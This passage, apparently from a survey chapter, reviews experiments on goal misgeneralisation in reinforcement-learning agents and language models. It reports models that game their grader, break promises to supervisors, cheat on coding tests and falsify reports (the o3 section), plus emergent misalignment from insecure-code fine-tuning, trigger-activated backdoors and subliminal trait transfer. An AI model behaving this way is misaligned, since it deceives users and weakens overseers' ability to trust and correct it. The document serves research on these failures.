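The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward without any benefit. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent encountered them more often than it earned rewards.

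### Monsters, trees and a bad guide

In these games, the researchers changed the levels between training and testing, but Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent itself causes the change. Monsters chase the agent around a grid that also contains apples and shields. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster, and the agent loses no points.

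One group of agents trained on games of 25 steps. Monsters are almost always present in games that short, so collecting shields makes sense. In test games of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, at the expense of apples. They still ate more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't keep collecting useless shields, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

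Apples earned points in the short games and shields never did, so the games contained evidence about the right goal. But an agent that always preferred shields still scored well within 25 steps. As with the agent that presses a button to light a lamp, training selected for good results in the situations that came up, and several goals led to such results.

In another game, which has no separate test, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. By the game's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce.

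At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear the whole grid, and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

Shah and colleagues count this as a case in which the agent had learned to chop as fast as possible instead of sustainably. But the agent might have had a good goal and a false belief about how trees grow, since it had never cleared the grid before. Both explanations fit its behaviour, and its later recovery doesn't show which is right, because losing reward could have corrected either mistake.

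The third example is more striking, partly because Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they didn't design it. It came out of earlier work on whether agents can learn from each other. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for reaching the correct next sphere, loses reward for reaching a wrong one, and can observe the rewards it has received. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present for part of the game, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

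The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway, losing reward again and again, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could see that it was losing reward, but in training its partner had never led it to a wrong sphere, so it had little reason to learn what to do about that. (Training also included a separate task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.)

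A simpler failure did less damage than following a bad guide. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent with the bad guide instead used its skill at getting around obstacles to reach one wrong sphere after another.

### Many agents and many choices

Each of these experiments covers one or two pairs of goals. Brown and Young collected much more data by testing every agent on hundreds of choices. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

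Goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 objects. The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all.

For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with every pair, and they counted how often it reached each object first.

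An agent's choices could have been erratic, because it had never had to choose between two objects during training. To check, the researchers scored each object with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent will prefer one to the other, as it does with a reward model's scores. For example, if one object scores 200 points higher than another, the agent has a 76% probability of preferring it.

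The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time. (This figure also covers a further 190 agents, most of which trained with an unrewarded object in the maze.)

So each agent had a fairly consistent ranking of objects, including objects it had never seen. This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour outside the training distribution has a simple structure, but weaker evidence that they represent goals, because an agent that headed for whatever looked most like its training object would also rank objects consistently.

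### Goals left over from earlier training

The two-stage agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on their second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. On average, the two-stage agents showed the same pattern.

Earlier goals could also prevent new ones from forming. When an agent that already valued red objects was trained on red crosses, it came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than did an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Since pursuing red was enough to lead it to the crosses, it had less to gain by learning about their shape.

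Brown and Young built a model that predicts such effects from an agent's training history alone. In a simplified version, an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. When an object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Each stage of training raises the goal object's value to a fixed target. Colour and shape share the increase in proportion to how quickly the network learns each one.

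The researchers estimated the target and these learning strengths from their data. The target was about 1.43. The strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If every value starts at zero and features don't affect each other (the full model drops both assumptions), the results are:

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
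| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

After the first stage, the agent in the last row already values a red cross at 0.81, so the second stage adds only 0.62, of which 0.41 goes to crosses. The agents in the first and last rows both end up valuing a red cross at 1.43, so they would do equally well at the task they trained on last. But given a choice between a blue cross and a red diamond, the agent in the first row would usually go for the cross and the agent in the last row for the diamond.

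The full model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% by a stricter measure that excludes games in which the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%, so training history matters a good deal. The order of the stages seems to matter less, because a version that left it out did almost as well as the full model. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of two-stage agents far better than chance.

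These results all come from one kind of network, one training method and one type of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than the result for any particular agent.

### Why shape won in one maze and colour in another

Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent trained on yellow lines had chosen by colour, preferring the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known tendency of convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained on yellow lines was also a convolutional network.

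Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the preference for the yellow gem by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They found that in the original game, shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

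The reason seems to be how a computer stores colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either channel. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line, but it can detect a yellow gem. It goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it prioritises colour over shape.

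To test this, the researchers trained 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. Some agents preferred a green line to a red one and others preferred the red, though they differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. Something else must also have been involved, since one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem.

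Differences in colour and resolution help explain the contrast between the two sets of mazes. The agent that chose the yellow gem had trained with a line whose colour appears in two colour channels, but the line in its test was missing from one of them. In the later mazes, red, green and blue objects each used a single channel. The later agents could also see shapes much more clearly, because each object filled a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In the largest of the original mazes, a square was less than 3 pixels wide.

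Shape also outweighs colour only on average. The diamond shape has a lower learning strength than the colour red, and the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young don't discuss the yellow gem, so it is uncertain how much each of these differences contributed.

### Wrong goals on the way to the right one

An agent can also temporarily learn a wrong goal, even when pursuing that goal fails in many of its training levels. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* and a follow-up study trained a mouse to find cheese on a grid. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) put the cheese in the top left corner in 40% of levels and in a random square in the rest.

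Training typically passed through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Next it headed for the top left corner, going through the cheese if a route there allowed it. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret suddenly fell and complexity suddenly rose. The researchers measured complexity by how precisely the weights had to be set to maintain the agent's performance.

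If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have been much like the mouse that always went to the corner. With slightly different settings, a substantial share of runs went directly from the first stage to the third.

Certain training levels helped the mouse reach the third stage. In one group of these, the cheese was right next to the corner and the mouse started along a nearby wall. When Elliott and colleagues removed this group from training, 67 of 100 runs reached the third stage, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed a different group and 96 of 105 when they removed none.

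They also looked inside the network. In the first stage, nearly all the complexity was in the last layers, which is consistent with the mouse ignoring the image. In the second stage, the layers that process the image became dominant. Early in the third, the mouse reached the cheese from everywhere, but the network still seemed to treat some starting positions separately, namely those from which going to the corner had already worked. The researchers suggest that it kept a simpler routine from the second stage for these positions. The difference faded with more training, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

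### How much the demonstrations prove

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be weak at the time, because all the examples came from demonstrations and none had caused harm in the real world. Some of the demonstrations also relied on very crude differences between training and testing.

This is a fair objection to using these experiments to estimate how common the fault is, since Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to display it. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the fault can happen, which needs only one good example. The differences also weren't always crude. The monster game only had to run for longer, and the tree-chopping agent's own progress created the difference. The agent with the bad guide is a mixed case, because it was trained for another purpose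 but researchers still chose a guide that was always wrong.

Hadshar also objects that researchers infer the goals from behaviour. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the monster and tree experiments, accepted this in an interview that the review quotes, saying of such a system, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." The problem can be serious. In the yellow gem experiment, some agents that seemed to have a preference for colour were probably unable to see the other object.

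Better tests can narrow down the possibilities, as the wall in CoinRun and the green line did. Researchers can also look inside small agents more easily than they could in 2023. Hadshar also mentions the reply that a capable system that behaves as if it had a wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internal workings. This is right about the behaviour researchers have already seen, but to predict what the system will do next, it still matters whether it has the goal of reaching the end of the level or just tends to move right.

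The third objection is that a wrong goal may look like incompetence outside the laboratory. A network that identifies tumours by the rulers in the photographs will be bad at identifying tumours, and Hadshar argues that people are unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong goals if the systems' capabilities fail too. This probably protects against many failures, but it wouldn't have caught the agent with the bad guide, because that agent did well as long as its guide was reliable.

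None of these replies gives a figure for how often correct rewards lead to wrong goals. Shah and colleagues propose measuring this by taking features that stayed constant in training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many of these changes reveal a wrong goal. Brown and Young have done something similar for colours and shapes, but only in mazes.

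## Experiments with language models trained on fixed examples

A language model is a network that predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then often fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the loss is the average of −ln p over the response's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. This is the same loss used for the digit network, with the prompt in place of the image and the response in place of the label.

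Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already imitate many kinds of writer, whereas a network that classifies digits is trained from random weights. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can therefore bring out behaviour that appears in none of them.

### A needless question and a harmful answer

Shah and colleagues described two early cases in 2022. In one, the fixed dataset was ten examples in a prompt to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, whose weights did not change. Each example was a dialogue in which the computer had to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, so it asked for their values and then gave the answer.

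The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. With one or three, the model generated questions about the right values. But for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it generated "What's 6?", although it was prompted to give the answer once it had all the values.

The ten examples fit the rule "ask for each unknown" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer" equally well. Shah and colleagues count the model's unnecessary questions as goal misgeneralisation, because it could still do the arithmetic. The model may equally have been copying the format of the prompt, where every answer began with a question.

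The other case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that the training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" earned about as much reward as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

They also doubt their own example, because the labellers may have preferred answers like this one. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers disagreed with each other. If they did prefer such answers, the fault was in the labels, and the model learned what they contained.

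### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which the response contained code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

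A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

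As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security course. Models fine-tuned on these examples mostly behaved well on other tasks. Since the responses were nearly the same in both datasets, the insecure code alone can't explain why the models behaved differently.

The researchers chose bad labels on purpose, so this isn't a case of a wrong goal learned from correct feedback. It is still relevant because "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit the 6,000 examples, just as shape and stroke width both fit the labels on the thick-pen images. None of the examples concerned dictators, so the labels didn't specify how the model should answer questions about them.

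### Evidence about the author

One explanation is that the examples serve as evidence during training about who wrote them. For example, suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the writer it is imitating means well, and suppose a malicious writer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. After two such examples the odds are 99 to 100, and after four they are 99 to 10,000. If the user instead asks for insecure code to use in teaching, both writers would supply it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1.

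This accounts for the control, but it can't be the full explanation. A model that updated in exactly this way would assign a probability near 1 to malice long before the 6,000th example, but the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers only some of the time. Perhaps a malicious writer also gives many ordinary answers, or fine-tuning strengthens both the narrow rule and the broad one.

### Whether a general change is easier to learn

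A second explanation is that gradient descent may more easily find a model that behaves badly everywhere than one that writes bad code but behaves well otherwise, because the latter has to treat code differently from everything else.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for narrow solutions by repeating one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules. They looked for runs that fitted the training examples at least as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong cases. This mildly supports the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, although a search over schedules for one dataset could easily have missed them.

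They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. Some of the pattern was therefore present before the fine-tuning on bad examples.

### A persona that was already in the model

Nadaf tested directly whether fine-tuning uses something that already exists in the model. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions. Nadaf gave the model the same response to read twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker.

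Nadaf repeated this for many responses in each of four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and found a few directions for each subject in which the activity tended to differ. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would, so the model seems to represent recklessness in a similar way whatever the topic.

The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activity. For a single direction u of length 1, removal means replacing the activity h with

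h − (u · h)u

which leaves everything in h except its component along u. Nadaf did this on every example throughout fine-tuning:

| Directions removed during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.7% |
| Random directions | 27.5% |
| Persona directions | 0.0% |

Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model's activity, without fine-tuning. As the amount increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

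Together, these results are strong evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on a structure that existed before training on the bad examples, but weaker evidence that this structure is separate from the narrow behaviour. With the persona directions removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training examples, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Removing the directions therefore didn't separate the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment. It may have left the model unable to learn to give reckless advice on any subject.

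The control with teaching requests also failed in this model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code with teaching requests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the author's intent explained the misalignment. The first training step pushed the model slightly more towards misalignment with the insecure code than with the teaching version, but by a measure that ignores the size of the step, ordinary harmless chat pushed it more than either.

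The timing and method of the intervention also matter. When Nadaf removed the persona directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering questions, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. In an experiment on a smaller model that Nadaf cites, Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activity away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of removing the component along it, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%.

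Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, varied the training examples instead. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an "evil" character. Two models fine-tuned on these answers became much more misaligned than copies fine-tuned on answers that were merely wrong. The copies showed almost no explicit malice. The models trained on the evil answers also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, while the copies' scores fell.

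This fits the persona explanation, but it is less surprising than the result with insecure code because the malice is visible in the examples. In another experiment, Su and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 bad answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to prompts without it. The models behaved almost normally unless the trigger appeared. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because a test set without the trigger would not have revealed the difference.

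The explanations are compatible. If a model already has a compact representation of a reckless speaker, strengthening that representation may be what makes the general solution easy to learn.

### Doubts about what the tests measure

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on emergent misalignment still depends too much on the original scoring method. Many studies use between a handful and about fifty questions, and the resulting misalignment rate changes with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Nadaf noticed one reason for this in a study whose judge gave only about ten different alignment scores. The number of answers below 30 therefore mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

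A single misalignment rate can also include answers that are incompetent rather than malicious. If fine-tuning has made a model worse at medicine, the model may recommend a dangerous dose by mistake, and the judge may count that answer as misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE, with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They test each model before and after fine-tuning, and also measure refusals, coherence and general ability. They leave out test items on the subject of the training data. For example, if a model was trained on insecure code, a request for malware doesn't count as a test outside the training domain.

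The researchers fine-tuned each of eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on good answers to the same prompts, which caused almost no misalignment. The effect is therefore real by this stricter standard, and it comes from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, which makes it doubtful that emergent misalignment is a single phenomenon with a single cause. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

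Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how experimental details can mislead. Its experiments at first suggested that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect turned out to depend on response length. With the lengths evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

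### Learning digits from noise

A person reading the insecure-code dataset can see that something is wrong with it. In another 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from examples in which a reader would find no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the version with language models. A teacher model, told in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats, continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on these numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the numbers contain no reference to cats. In a replication by Li, Ying and colleagues, reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the obsession.

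Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect with MNIST, where it is easier to analyse. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to read digits from labelled images, using only the ten digit outputs. Training does not target the three extra outputs, but they change because they depend on the same earlier layers.

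The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It trains to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, and never sees a digit or a label during training. When Kitkana and Arora then tested the student's ten digit outputs on real digits, it classified 55.28% of the test images correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

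### Why matching the extra outputs works

The mathematics is simplest when the student's weights θ are close to the teacher's weights θ_T. Let g be the list of slopes of one extra output on one noise image, with a slope for each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · (θ_T − θ). A gradient descent step of size ε on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

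ε [g · (θ_T − θ)] g

To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply the step by the direction from one to the other:

ε [g · (θ_T − θ)]²

A square is never negative, so a small enough step moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, but not away.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student network each have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which start at zero, and learning to read digits moves the teacher's weights to (2, 1). If an extra output is w₁ − w₂ on one noise image and w₁ + w₂ on another, the teacher's outputs are 1 and 3. Only the weights (2, 1) produce both outputs, so a student trained to match them ends up with the weights the teacher learned from digit labels, without being trained on any digit images.

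The argument needs the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, or nearly the same. Otherwise a given weight may do a different job in each network, and matching the teacher's outputs need not make the student work like the teacher. Li and colleagues tested this condition on MNIST with a smaller network:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
| --- | --- |
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
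| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training at all | 8.37% |

Training on the extra outputs can't change the last-layer weights for the ten digit outputs, so those weights keep their random starting values. They are still useful to the student because the teacher's earlier layers learned to work with a last layer that started from the same values. When Li and colleagues let only the earlier layers change, accuracy was still 73.11%.

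Real training takes many steps, and the weights don't stay close to where they began. So Kitkana and Arora measured at each step whether matching the extra outputs also reduced the loss on digits. It did on about 78% of steps, but only very slightly. They then removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition. The student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%, so two students with practically the same training loss could differ completely in whether they could recognize digits.

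### Whether language models need the same start

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with language models, a teacher and student shared starting weights if both came from the same trained model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that this matters because the numbers the student is trained on are close to noise. On that account, the student can pick up a preference for cats from the numbers only if its internal structure links them to that preference in the same way as the teacher's does.

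Newer evidence suggests that the condition is less strict than this for small language models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, that differ in their starting weights, in the order of their original training text, or in both. The researchers trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured a certain animal, using many different settings. They counted how often a student favoured that animal more than every comparison student did, and by how much its probability of naming the animal had risen in those cases:

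| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the effect in the last row is far larger than chance would produce, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. Tang and colleagues may have found part of the reason some of the preference is passed on without one. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred as often as the teacher's first numbers did. In Pythia, these still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference between copies of the same model. A different model might also be able to pick up such a simple signal.

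Subliminal learning is a poor guide to what happens when people label a dataset, because people don't share starting weights with a network. It matters more when developers train one model on another's outputs, which is now common. Checking every example for bad content would not be enough then, because the model being trained may pick up a trait of the other model even from harmless examples.

### Asking whose side a model takes

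The insecure-code and number datasets are fixed, but developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs. Such a model could learn to do what its developers intend or what its grader rewards. As with the evaluation simulator, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

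*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* separates seeking reward from following users' preferences by changing what a model believes. The researchers wrote thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and users prefer the opposite. The documents might say that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

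Let R₁ be the share of programs with double quotes when the grader supposedly rewards them, and R₂ the share when users supposedly prefer them. The measure is

ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

For instance, shares of 70% and 30% give a result of about 1.7, which means the model favors the grader. A negative number would mean it favors users.

The training documents always describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like the same things. The researchers used documents instead of a note in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a note as a test. To check their measure, they first trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users,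 which still sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The models' behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

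A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
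| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. This is good evidence that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, and the researchers found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports.

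These versions of o3 learned their habits through reinforcement learning, not from a fixed set of labels, and OpenAI's safety training might have changed the result. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence about labelled datasets. It is more direct evidence about reward-seeking, which the toy models of training predict will spread as tasks become more varied.

### Good behaviour that spreads

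If bad examples in one area can make a model worse in general, good ones might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). Like the o3 study, theirs used reinforcement learning, so there were no fixed correct responses. A language model generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits in 12 areas of life. Each conversation came with a list of what a good reply should and shouldn't do, and the reward depended on that list.

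These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations built by other people, or by OpenAI for other purposes, on subjects such as deception, cheating on programming tests and medical advice. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

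In the clearest test of generalisation, a model was trained only on conversations about health. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One evaluation used programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the health conversations concerned programming.

The researchers also checked whether the conversations themselves caused the gains. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the beneficial traits had improved on seven of them. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, much as the result of the insecure code experiment depended on the request.

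The model with the extra training refused to answer more often than the comparison model, which could make it look safer. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to induce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show whether the beneficial conversations made the model more robust or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would have done so.

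This is substantial evidence that intended behaviour can generalise well beyond its training examples, though Samyani and Jozdien replicated the result clearly in only one open model. It is also hard to say how much the evaluations differed from the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of cheating in code and a conversation about medical honesty may both depend on the same tendency towards honesty. They see this as part of their hypothesis, and it is what a designer would hope for.

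The gains may have come from the model becoming better at recognising evaluations. To check, the researchers looked separately at 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations. The model improved on 14 of them, so the gains weren't confined to artificial tests. However, the average gain on these 16 was only 3.6 points, well below the average for the whole set. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or part of the larger gain may come from the model behaving better when it detects a test. These explanations predict different behaviour in a model that comes to believe its grader rewards something else. The o3 researchers wrote their documents to instil this kind of belief.
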